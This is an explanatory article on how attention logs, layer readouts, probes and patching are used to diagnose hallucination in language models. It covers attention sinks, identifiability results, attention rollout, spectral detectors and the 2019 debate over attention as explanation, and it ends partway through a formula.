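# Reading attention logs and intermediate traces to diagnose hallucination in language models

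## What a language model's internal records contain

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one small piece at a time. Sometimes the continuation contradicts a document the user supplied, or states something false about the world, as fluently as a correct answer. Both failures are called hallucination. For each piece of text, researchers can record how heavily each point in the text drew on each earlier point, the network's internal values at each stage of processing, and the probability of every alternative. Many recent models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Researchers study these records, loosely called attention logs and intermediate traces, to find out which parts of an input a model used and how probable competing answers were at each stage before the output. They also hope to use the records to detect hallucinations.

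For example, a user might supply the passage "The old library opened in 1931. The new library opened in 1954." and ask, "When did the new library open?" The right answer is 1954, and the obvious wrong answer is 1931, which appears in a similar sentence in the same passage.

### From text to one new token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. The model first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. One version of the Llama model, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). For simplicity, the library example will count each year as one token. An embedding table then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers.

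The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and a feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, the feed-forward blocks hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters, so a record of attention alone leaves out most of the model.

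Neither component overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running total at a position is the residual stream. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the vector at position $u$ after layer $l$ is

$$x_u^{l} = x_u^{l-1} + \sum_{h} \text{head}_{h}^{l}(u) + \text{FFN}^{l}(u).$$

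Components can pass information to one another across layers and positions only through these vectors, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out in a formal proposition. Whatever the model takes from the passage therefore has to travel through them.

The model computes the vector at each position using only that position and earlier ones. In the example, the vector at "1931" can't contain information about the new library, because that sentence comes later. The vector at "1954" may well contain information about 1931. The question follows the passage, so neither date's vector can reflect what the user asked, and the model has to choose between the dates at the question's tokens or after them.

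After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

Because every component only adds to the stream, the final score for a candidate token $t$ splits into parts:

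$$\text{score}(t) = \Big(x_n^0 + \sum_{l,h}\text{head}_h^l(n) + \sum_l \text{FFN}^l(n)\Big)\cdot w_t,$$

where $n$ is the final position, $x_n^0$ the embedding of the token there, and $w_t$ the column of the unembedding matrix that belongs to $t$. (The split is exact only if one treats the model's normalisation steps, which rescale the vectors, as fixed.) The part that comes from a single head is its head contribution: the amount by which that head directly raises or lowers the score of, say, "1954". It leaves out indirect effects. A head may add nothing to the score of "1954" itself and still change what later heads read.

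### What one attention head does

At position $u$, a head produces a weighted average of what earlier positions offer:

$$\text{output}(u) = \sum_{i \le u} A(u,i)\,V(i).$$

$A(u,i)$ is the attention weight, the share of the head's reading at token $u$ that goes to token $i$. The head computes a query vector from position $u$ and a key vector from each position $i$, scores how well each key matches the query, and applies a softmax to the scores. The resulting weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 at each position $u$, so weight that goes to one date is unavailable to the other.

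$V(i)$ is the value vector, the content that the head would copy from token $i$. The head computes it from the residual stream at that position, using one learned matrix to extract the content and another to project it back to the stream's width. So $V(i)$ reflects whatever earlier layers have written at position $i$, which may include much more than the identity of the token.

A head's effect on the answer depends on both its attention weights and its value vectors, as an invented example shows. Suppose that at the last token before the answer, a head gives weight 0.7 to "1954", 0.2 to "1931", and 0.1 to the first token of the text, which often draws attention whatever its meaning (an attention sink). At full weight, the value vector at "1954" would add 5 points to the score of the answer 1954, the one at "1931" would add 5 points to the score of the answer 1931, and the first token's would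 add nothing to either. The head therefore adds 3.5 points to 1954 and 1 point to 1931. If the value vector at "1931" were four times as strong and the attention weights stayed the same, the head would add 4 points to 1931 and still 3.5 to 1954, pushing the model towards the wrong answer.

### The records and who can obtain them

An attention log stores the weights $A(u,i)$ of all heads and layers for one run, usually without the value vectors. It gets large quickly. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads. On a text of 1,000 tokens, each head produces about half a million weights, for a total of about 512 million.

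| Record | Contents for one run | From a model with open weights | From a hosted commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention log | Every attention weight, by head and layer | Yes | No |
| Layer states | The residual stream at each position after each layer | Yes | No |
| Token probabilities | How likely each candidate was as the next token | Yes | Depends on the model and its settings |
| Written reasoning | The text a model produces before its answer | Yes, in full | Usually a summary, if anything |

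Layer states are long vectors that people can't interpret by reading them, so researchers use layer readouts and probes. A layer readout decodes an intermediate layer as if it were the last, which gives the answer probabilities at that stage. The logit lens is the simplest version. Tracking the scores of candidate answers, such as 1954 and 1931, from layer to layer gives a candidate trajectory. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the vectors to predict a label, such as "hallucinated".

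All of this requires access to the network itself. Researchers outside the companies that own closed models are therefore limited to models with open weights, whose parameters anyone may download. They do not have to own the hardware. The PatchLens tool, for example, works on open models that the National Deep Inference Fabric, a research service, runs remotely.

Users of hosted models can see only what the provider returns, and token probabilities are available only for some models and settings. A developer in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* posted the error that OpenAI's interface gives for models in the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" (logprobs are the logarithms of the token probabilities). Microsoft lists the same restriction in its documentation for OpenAI's older o-series. Turning reasoning off can restore the probabilities. Another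 developer, in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, got them reliably with the reasoning effort set to "none", but lost them when requesting output in a fixed format.

Providers of hosted models often withhold the raw text of a model's reasoning. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, the company does not expose this text but supplies a summary on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement, with an encrypted record of the reasoning and an optional summary. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the guide for the Claude models, says that recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 return no reasoning text by default, and that users who ask for it get a summary written by a different model. A person who studies the reasoning of a hosted model therefore works from a summary rather than the text that the answering model produced. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models are an exception.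 OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to read their reasoning in full and advises developers against showing it to end users.

Written reasoning also differs from the other records in that it consists of output tokens, which the model can attend to like any other text once it has written them. Attention weights and layer states are by-products of computing a single token. If the reasoning in the library case contains the sentence "the new one opened in 1931", the model may later copy the year from that sentence without returning to the passage.

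### Two kinds of hallucination

A context hallucination is a statement that contradicts the text or image the model received, or that isn't supported by it. For example, a model hallucinates in this sense if it answers a question about a town with "1931" when the passage it was given has a different year or none. A factual hallucination is a false statement that the model produces from memory, meaning from what its parameters retain from training. If the model gets the same question about a real town without the passage and answers with the wrong year, that is a factual hallucination.

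A context hallucination can be factually correct. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers 1998 when its source document gives 2001 as the year Google was founded. The answer is correct, but it contradicts the source.

Much of the literature instead uses the words "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but inconsistently. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces the history of the term "hallucination". Researchers in machine translation first used it for translations unrelated to the source sentence. In work on summaries, it came to cover any passage the source document does not support, even a correct one. Under the standard division that followed, a hallucination is intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source cannot confirm it.

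Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, keep the two terms but define extrinsic hallucination differently, as output inconsistent with the model's training data. Intrinsic hallucination is output inconsistent with the input. Suppose the model adds that the mayor opened the new library. Under the older division this is extrinsic, because the passage doesn't mention it. Bang and colleagues count unsupported content as intrinsic, but their definition of extrinsic also includes statements that the input can neither support nor refute, so the claim about the mayor arguably fits both. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) uses "intrinsic" in a third sense, "internal inconsistency". *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) replaces the pair with "factuality" and "faithfulness" hallucination, the latter being roughly a context hallucination.

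Because of this disagreement, a result for a detector of "extrinsic" hallucinations may refer to invented additions to a summary in one paper and faulty recall with no document in the next. Definitions also differ on outdated answers. Bang and colleagues do not count an answer as a hallucination if it agrees with the training data but has gone out of date. Under the definition of factual hallucination above, it does count, because it is false and comes from memory.

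Under each of these definitions, the label comes from comparing the answer with something outside the computation, namely the passage, the training data or the world. Attention weights don't include the label "hallucinated", so an investigator has to establish a link between it and the internal records.

### Where an answer about supplied material can go wrong

The model may fail to attend to the evidence. At the end of the question, the heads that retrieve dates attend mostly to "1931" or to words in the question, and little to "1954", so the information needed for the right answer doesn't reach that position.

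The model may instead attend to the evidence but extract the wrong content. Most of the attention weight falls on "1954", but the content the heads pass on favours 1931. This can happen because the vector at "1954" can already contain information that earlier layers brought over from the first sentence. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) describes such a case, in which the model locates its target but the content of competing items corrupts the decision. *VELD-QA* (2026), a dataset of questions about long documents, shows similar errors in model outputs, where the model cites the correct page but takes the wrong value from it. The comparison is limited because a citation is not an attention weight.

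The model may also extract the right content and lose it later. In this case, 1954 has the highest score at first, but later layers raise the score of 1931, or of a year the model learned in training, above it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) describes this pattern for questions about footballers' current clubs, where the club named on a retrieved web page scores higher than an outdated club in the upper layers but lower in the final ones.

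*MMLongCite* (2025), a test of models that read long documents with images, uses a coarser division between "Failure to See" and "Failure to Use", where the second label covers both wrong extraction and later loss. Separating these two is useful because different records help diagnose them. The attention log helps show whether the model attended to the evidence, if the investigator knows where the evidence is, but the heads' outputs are needed to show what the heads extracted. A later loss appears, if at all, in the candidate trajectory.

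Correct answers need checking too. A model may give the right year without using the passage, because it remembers it. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, proposes a way to measure this without opening the model. One puts the same questions with no evidence, with the relevant evidence alone, and with the evidence inside a long or retrieved text, and computes

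$$\frac{S_{\text{context}} - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{evidence alone}} - S_{\text{none}}},$$

where each $S$ is the model's score in that condition. If a model gets 30% right with no evidence, 90% with the evidence alone and 60% with the full document, it has recovered half of the possible gain. The ratio has no meaning where the evidence alone brings no gain. It also describes groups of questions and behaviour only; Xia does not claim to identify the computation behind any single answer.

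### Faithful explanations, causes and detector scores

An explanation of a model's answer is faithful if it reports what in fact produced the answer. It is plausible if it looks convincing to a reader. A heat map that colours "1954" brightly is a very plausible account of why the model answered 1954, and it would look just as good if the year had come from memory. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, call each attention weight "a direct indication" of how important an input is relative to the others. That is a claim of faithfulness, and it needs evidence beyond the appeal of the picture. Readers are easy to mislead here: Lincroft and colleagues cite research in which users took highlighted regions to be causes although the model did not rely on them. (The "faithfulness" of a summary to its source document is a separate matter that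 happens to share the word.)

An internal signal can also predict an error without causing it. Suppose attention tends to be more spread out when a model is about to give a wrong date. A detector that uses this pattern can work well even if a confusing passage causes both the spread and the error. Similarly, a probe that reads the correct year from a layer state shows that the information is present there, but not that the model uses it.

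Testing for causes requires intervention, usually by patching. In the library case, this takes three runs. In the first, the investigator gives the model an altered passage in which the new library opened in 1962 and stores the internal values. The second run uses the original passage, and the model answers 1954. The third repeats the second but replaces one internal value, such as the vector at the date in layer 20, with the corresponding value from the first run. If the answer changes to 1962, replacing that value was enough to produce the change in this setting. If the answer stays at 1954, the information that mattered was somewhere else.

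The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the detector gives a random hallucinated answer a higher score than a random correct one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Suppose a detector scores two hallucinated answers at 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The hallucinated answer scores higher in five of the six hallucinated-correct pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

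The measure depends only on the ranking, not on how common hallucinations are. This is convenient for comparing detectors but can mislead anyone who wants to use one. For example, a detector might catch 80% of hallucinated answers at some threshold and wrongly flag 10% of correct ones, which is respectable. If 20 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, it would flag 16 of them along with 98 correct answers, so about six in seven flagged answers would be correct.

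## What attention weights can identify in principle

An attention log is an exact record. If it shows a weight of 0.7 for "1954" at some head, that head multiplied the token's value vector by 0.7. But several mathematical results limit what an investigator can infer from that weight about which inputs the model used, even if the log is complete.

### Attention weight and contribution

A large attention weight need not mean a large contribution to a head's output, because the output also depends on the value vectors. Suppose a head gives weight 0.9 to a token whose value vector has length 0.1, and weight 0.1 to a token whose value vector has length 5. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.09, and the second contributes one of length 0.5, which is more than five times as long.

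Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring a token's contribution by the product of weight and length,

$$\lVert A(u,i)\,V(i)\rVert = A(u,i)\,\lVert V(i)\rVert.$$

Kobayashi and colleagues compared attention weights with the lengths of value vectors in BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had found that BERT's heads give very large weights to full stops, commas and the marker that separates two passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these tokens contribute little because their value vectors are short where the weights are large. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Shorter value vectors also reduce the contribution of common words. Rarer words tend to have longer value vectors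 (a correlation of 0.75), but a word's rarity has almost no relation to its attention weight (0.06).

The same paper uses attention in a German-to-English translation system to infer which German word each English word came from, and compares the results with alignments made by people. The products of weight and length gave more accurate alignments than the weights alone.

A vector's length isn't enough to measure its effect on the answer either. A long vector may point in a direction that makes no difference to the choice between 1954 and 1931, and two long vectors may cancel. Measuring a head's contribution to an answer's score avoids both problems for the head's direct effect. Anyone with the model's parameters and layer states can compute this contribution, but the stored attention weights alone aren't enough.

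Attention weights are better evidence that a token contributed little than that it contributed much. A token with a large weight may contribute nothing, but one with a tiny weight can matter only if its value vector is unusually long. In the BERT head where these lengths varied most, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so comparing two tokens by weight alone could misjudge their relative contributions by a factor of about 13 at most. A weight of 0.0001 on "1954" would be fairly good evidence that this head copied nothing useful from that position.

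### Attention sinks

The mismatch between weight and contribution is most extreme at attention sinks, a term that comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). In a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of the attention goes to the marker that opens the text, according to Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted the heads that give the first token an average weight above 0.3. In Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads did so on ordinary text and 91% on random strings of tokens, so this attention sink can't depend much on the text's meaning. They found sinks even in a model with 14 million parameters. They also found that the first token's value vectors in Llama 3 8B are much shorter than those of other tokens, as Kobayashi and colleagues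 had found for BERT's separator token.

One explanation for attention sinks is that softmax forces the weights to sum to 1. Even when no token is relevant, a head's weight must go somewhere, and the first token is always available. Gu and colleagues tested this by training models with a function that scores each token separately and doesn't make the weights sum to 1. No sinks appeared in models of up to a billion parameters. This is good evidence that normalisation is at least part of the cause, though the experiment didn't include models as large as current ones.

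To explain what a model gains from sinks, Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the opening marker. Of the tokens they plotted, the marker has the shortest value vector, so by default the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. They argue that sinks also keep the vectors at different positions from blending together over many layers. To test this, they changed one word in a prompt, for example "greatest" to "best", and found that the change spread much further after they removed the opening marker. But removing the marker also gives the model an input unlike those it was trained on, which may account for some of the difference.

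Attention to a sink may not always be idle. *Attention Sinks* (2025) presents evidence that tokens attending to the same sink receive a shared feature, a kind of tag, which later layers can use. Sinks also probably have several causes, since *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) finds that each component involved in producing GPT-2's sinks is missing from some other model that still has sinks.

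Sinks can obscure which tokens contribute most to a head's output. Suppose the last token of the library question gives 0.80 of its attention to the first token of the text, 0.15 to "1954" and 0.05 to everything else. "1954" may account for nearly all of the head's output, even though a heat map would make it look as if the head ignored the passage. Deleting the first token from the log and rescaling the remaining weights removes that sink but misses any others. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025), which covers 11 model families, reports weaker sinks at other tokens, which arise mostly in the middle layers and last for a varying number of layers. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that the main sink in Llama-2-7B appears at the same layer where the first token's residual-stream vector suddenly becomes very long, which offers one way to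 locate it. Deleting sinks may also discard a useful signal, since a detector called SinkProbe relies on them.

### Different attention maps with the same output

Suppose three tokens have the value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). An attention head outputs (0.5, 0.5) whether its weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0) or (0, 0, 1). Every later step receives the same vector, so the model gives the same answer even though the third token's weight is 0 in one case and 1 in the other. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, but the positive weights (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) also both give (0.5, 0.5).

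The example works because the third vector happens to lie halfway between the other two. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that on long texts such coincidences are unavoidable. Let $A$ be the matrix of a head's weights and $T$ the matrix whose rows are its value vectors, so that the head's output is $AT$. If some matrix $\tilde{A}$ satisfies $\tilde{A}T = 0$, then

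$$(A + \tilde{A})\,T = AT,$$

and no later part of the model can register the difference. The question is whether such an $\tilde{A}$ exists when $A + \tilde{A}$ also has to be a proper set of attention weights.

Each head works with vectors of a small fixed width $d$, commonly 64 or 128, so $T$ has rank at most $d$ even if the text has $n = 1{,}000$ tokens. The changes to one row of weights that leave the output alone therefore form a space of at least $n - d$ dimensions. Requiring the new weights to sum to 1 removes at most one of them. The new weights must not be negative either, but softmax weights are all above zero, so any sufficiently small change is allowed. Whenever

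$$n > d + 1,$$

infinitely many attention maps give exactly the same output. For a head of width 128 at the end of a 1,000-token text, there are at least 871 independent directions in which the weights could change without any effect.

When a head is sharply focused, its weights can change less without changing its output, because weights already close to zero can't be reduced much before they become negative. If all the weight falls on one token, an alternative map exists only if that token's value vector is a weighted average of the others. So the theorem matters least for heads that put nearly all their weight on one date, provided the date isn't acting as a sink.

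Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, whose heads have width 64, effective attention equals the recorded attention on texts shorter than 64 tokens and diverges from it as texts get longer. The peak of attention on the separator in the middle layers disappears, which agrees with the finding about short value vectors, reached by a different method. However, effective weights can be negative and need not sum to 1, so they can't be read as proportions. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant that remains a probability distribution.

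Brunner and colleagues prove that many different attention weights would have given the same output, so an investigator can't work back from the output to the weights. How much this undermines attention as an explanation depends on which alternative weights one counts. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts only those that the head's own query and key computation could produce, which is a much stricter condition. For a given input, a trained model computes only one attention map, and the log records that map.

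Attention maps that produce the same output can still produce different outputs after a value vector changes. In the three-token example, if an investigator patches the third value vector from (0.5, 0.5) to (2, 2), the output stays the same under weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) but becomes (2, 2) under (0, 0, 1). The recorded weights therefore carry information about what would happen if the content at a position changed, which investigators often want to know.

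### Positions that already mix several tokens

An attention log labels each weight with a position in the text, but from the second layer onwards, the vector at that position also contains information from other positions.

Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT by computing how sensitive each vector is to each input token. A token accounted for a median of 30.6% of the vector at its own position after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. In the last two layers, some other token was the largest single contributor in 30% of cases. Even so, a simple trained mapping could recover the original token from the last layer's vectors 93% of the time, so the labels are still informative even when a vector consists mostly of context.

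Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input. Both treat the model as a network of links between positions in successive layers. To account for the residual stream, which carries each position's old vector forward, they average a layer's attention matrix $W$ with the identity matrix:

$$\hat{A}_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I.$$

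Attention rollout multiplies these matrices through the layers, $\hat{A}_L \cdots \hat{A}_2 \hat{A}_1$. A path's weight is the product of the weights along it, and a token's total is the sum over all paths that lead back to it. Attention flow treats each weight as a capacity and computes the maximum flow from the final position back to each input token, so no path can carry more than its smallest weight.

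A small example is a model with two layers and one head in each. In layer 1, the position of "1954" gives 0.6 of its attention to "1931" and 0.4 to itself, and the question's last token attends only to itself. In layer 2, the question's last token gives 0.8 of its attention to "1954" and 0.2 to itself.

| Measure at the question's last token | "1931" | "1954" | The token itself |
|---|---|---|---|
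| Recorded weights in layer 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Rollout | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Flow | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The recorded weights in layer 2 show no connection to "1931". Rollout includes the indirect route through "1954". It averages each attention matrix with the identity matrix, which gives the route's two links weights of 0.4 and 0.3, and multiplies these to get 0.12. Flow gives 0.3, the smaller of the two weights. The flow values add up to more than 1 because the method computes each token's maximum flow separately.

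Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer model that they trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a blank and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. The recorded weights of the last layer had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with this measure, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. In the first layer, where little mixing has happened, the recorded weights reached 0.69. On a pretrained sentiment classifier, where they used gradients as the comparison instead, the correlations for recorded weights, rollout and flow were all below 0.15.

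Both methods treat attention weights as a measure of how much information is passed on, but the examples with short and long value vectors show that they aren't. Both also leave out the feed-forward blocks, and Abnar and Zuidema set the equal split between attention and the residual stream by convention, not by measurement. In this form the methods average over heads, which can obscure a single head that retrieves the date when many others don't. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the model's vectors develop.

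Rollout and flow have further problems in models that generate text. Abnar and Zuidema used a model that reads in both directions, and warned that in left-to-right models both methods would favour the earliest tokens, because more positions can attend to them. Sinks presumably make this worse. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a left-to-right model and compared it with a new method that perturbs attention and measures the effect on the output. Scored on how precisely they picked out the relevant text in a question-answering dataset, rollout got 23.1 and the new method got 73.7. Although the comparison comes from the paper proposing the rival method, it identifies a real limitation of rollout, which takes no account of which answer the model gives. At the last token of the library question, rollout gives the same numbers for 1931 and 1954, so it can't show which answer a token supported. Flow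 has the same limitation and also needs far more computation, which grows with the fourth power of the text's length.

Rollout can still help find routes worth testing. When the rollout value for "1931" is substantial, a weight on "1954" may be bringing in content from the other sentence.

### What spectral summaries discard

Hallucination detectors usually reduce each attention map to a few numbers. Some use the map's spectrum, meaning its eigenvalues or singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its main directions). *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) examines what such summaries can't distinguish.

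They first rescale the attention map. If $B_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and $d_j$ is the total weight that token $j$ receives, the rescaled entry is $M_{ij} = B_{ij}/\sqrt{d_j}$. Any square matrix splits into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part,

$$M = \underbrace{\tfrac12\,(M + M^\top)}_{M_{\text{sym}}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12\,(M - M^\top)}_{M_{\text{asym}}},$$

where $M^\top$ is the transpose, the matrix with rows and columns exchanged. Transposing reverses the direction of every link: if token 2 reads token 1 in $M$, token 1 reads token 2 in $M^\top$. It leaves the symmetric part as it is and flips the sign of the antisymmetric part.

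The smallest example has two tokens:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

These two matrices move information in opposite directions, but both have singular values 1 and 0. Every matrix has the same singular values as its transpose, because if $M = U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $M$, then $M^\top = V\Sigma U^\top$, with the same $\Sigma$. Any score computed only from singular values, or from the eigenvalues of $M_{\text{sym}}$, is therefore the same for a map and its reverse. Dahlem and colleagues call this orientation blindness. They also show that if a score varies smoothly with the map, reversing the map changes the score by at most an amount proportional to the size of the antisymmetric part.

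The theorem covers LapEigvals, which uses eigenvalues derived from attention maps, and the attention-based part of a detector called LLM-Check. It doesn't limit EigenTrack or the part of LLM-Check that uses layer states, because neither analyses attention maps. Dahlem and colleagues also count Lookback Lens among the affected methods, which is harder to accept. That detector uses a ratio comparing the attention a new token gives to the supplied context with the attention it gives to text the model has already generated. Reversing the map would replace attention given with attention received, which would generally change the ratio.

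Losing the direction of attention is less of a problem for models that write from left to right. In these models, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the model could not produce the reverse of an attention map unless every token attended only to itself. Knowing that a model writes from left to right is therefore enough to determine the direction.

Singular values also stay the same when two columns of a matrix are swapped, and this loss of information matters more for diagnosing misread inputs. Suppose that only the last token of the library question attends to either date, giving 0.8 to "1931" and 0.1 to "1954". Swapping the two weights would leave every singular value unchanged. A detector restricted to singular values therefore could not tell whether the head attended mainly to the old library's date or the new one's, although someone with the full attention map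 and the positions of the two dates could.

Spectral summaries can still describe the overall pattern of attention. Dahlem and colleagues use conductance, which measures how easily attention crosses between groups of tokens. For a set $S$ of positions, counting a position separately as a reader and as a source, it is

$$\phi(S) = \frac{\text{attention crossing between } S \text{ and the rest}}{\text{total attention on the smaller side}},$$

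and the map's conductance is the lowest value over all possible sets. A low value indicates a bottleneck, with attention confined to narrow groups, and a high value indicates attention spread widely. The second-largest singular value $\sigma_2$ gives bounds on it: $\phi^2/2 \le 1 - \sigma_2 \le 2\phi$.

They tested such measures on three benchmarks that supply correct and hallucinated answers. The models only read these answers, so the experiments show how a model processes a false answer it is given, not what happens as it produces one. On some benchmarks, answer length alone separates correct answers from hallucinated ones well, so they compared answers of similar length.

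Dahlem and colleagues report a length-controlled AUROC of 0.62 to 0.84 for the conductance measures. This range matches the scores of three measures for one small model, Pythia-160M, on HaluEval, a general benchmark. Across the four small models they studied most closely, the same measures scored 0.55 to 0.84 on HaluEval, 0.53 to 0.68 on the medical benchmark MedHallu, and 0.53 to 0.61 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Two of the measures also scored 0.66 to 0.79 on HaluEval in newer models of up to 8 billion parameters.

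All of these scores are somewhat generous because Dahlem and colleagues used the labels to decide, for each measure, whether high or low values indicated hallucination, so no score could fall below 0.5. For conductance, the direction differs between benchmarks. In HaluEval, 47.5% of the hallucinated answers fell in the third of samples with the lowest conductance, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In MedHallu, 45.1% fell in the third with the highest conductance. A detector that learned the direction from HaluEval would therefore tend to rank hallucinated MedHallu answers as less likely to be hallucinated than correct ones.

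Dahlem and colleagues interpret the reversal as two kinds of failure, with attention too concentrated in one benchmark and too diffuse in the other. That is possible, but the evidence is uneven. The effect in MedHallu is much weaker. On HaluEval, nearly all the long answers are hallucinated and almost none of the short ones are, so there are few hallucinated and correct answers of similar length to compare. The direction was consistent across answer lengths in only 7 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. They estimate that determining the direction for a new setting would take 50 to 100 labelled examples.

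## Tests of whether attention shows which inputs mattered

Attention weights can misrepresent what a model used. How often this happens can't be worked out from the mathematics, so researchers measure it by changing the weights or the input text and observing the output. If a heavily attended word mattered, removing it should change the model's prediction.

### The dispute of 2019

The best-known tests date from 2019 and were run on small classifiers, not models that write text. Typically, a recurrent network reads the text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction, such as whether a film review is positive. Each text has only one set of attention weights, which researchers often presented as a heat map explaining the prediction.

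Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained such models on film reviews, news articles, tweets, hospital discharge summaries and several question-answering and inference tasks. They compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a tiny change in the word's input, here with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical).

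On IMDB film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, and between attention and leave-one-out it was about 0.3. On newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, the averages were all between 0.05 and 0.14. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simpler one that processes each word separately, the agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. This suggests that the recurrent network, which mixes information between words, causes the mismatch.

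Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither gradients nor leave-one-out is a ground truth for importance, and that the many irrelevant words in a text may add noise to τ. Noise alone is unlikely to explain attention's low agreement with these two measures, because it should also have lowered their agreement with each other. On average, τ between gradients and leave-one-out was more than 0.2 higher than τ between attention and leave-one-out.

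In a second set of experiments, they changed the attention weights of trained models without changing the word vectors. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the prediction, even when one word had originally received a large weight. They also searched for adversarial maps, which are sets of weights that differ as much as possible from the recorded ones while changing the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between maps by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical maps and about 0.69 for maps with no overlap. For many texts, the search found maps with a divergence close to 0.69. In one negative film review, the recorded map highlighted "waste" and the adversarial map highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 with either. The main exception was discharge summaries of patients with diabetes, where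 changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words strongly predict the outcome in those cases.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights at least rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten classes. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and ran the final layer again. Without rescaling, the weighted average passed to the final layer would shrink towards zero, to values that layer had never received in training.

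Removing the item with the largest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random item. When it didn't, the two items tended to have similar weights. But most of the changes were small. In 84% to 90% of test documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class.

Serrano and Smith then removed items one at a time until the class changed, ordering them either by attention or by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In each of the 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, documents where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. Many documents kept their class until a large share of the items had been removed. In models without this mixing, the class changed much sooner, and attention ranked the items about as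 well as gradients did, or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's result for their simpler network.

### The reply, and which objections survive

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation experiments convincing but rejected the argument from adversarial maps. Jain and Wallace had constructed a separate map for each text, whereas a trained model computes its attention weights with the same parameters for every text. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so it is unsurprising that some other set of weights produces the same result. They argued that a fair comparison requires a complete model that makes the same predictions with different attention on all texts.

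To see whether such rivals exist, they trained a new model $a$ against an ordinary model $b$, minimising

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b).$$

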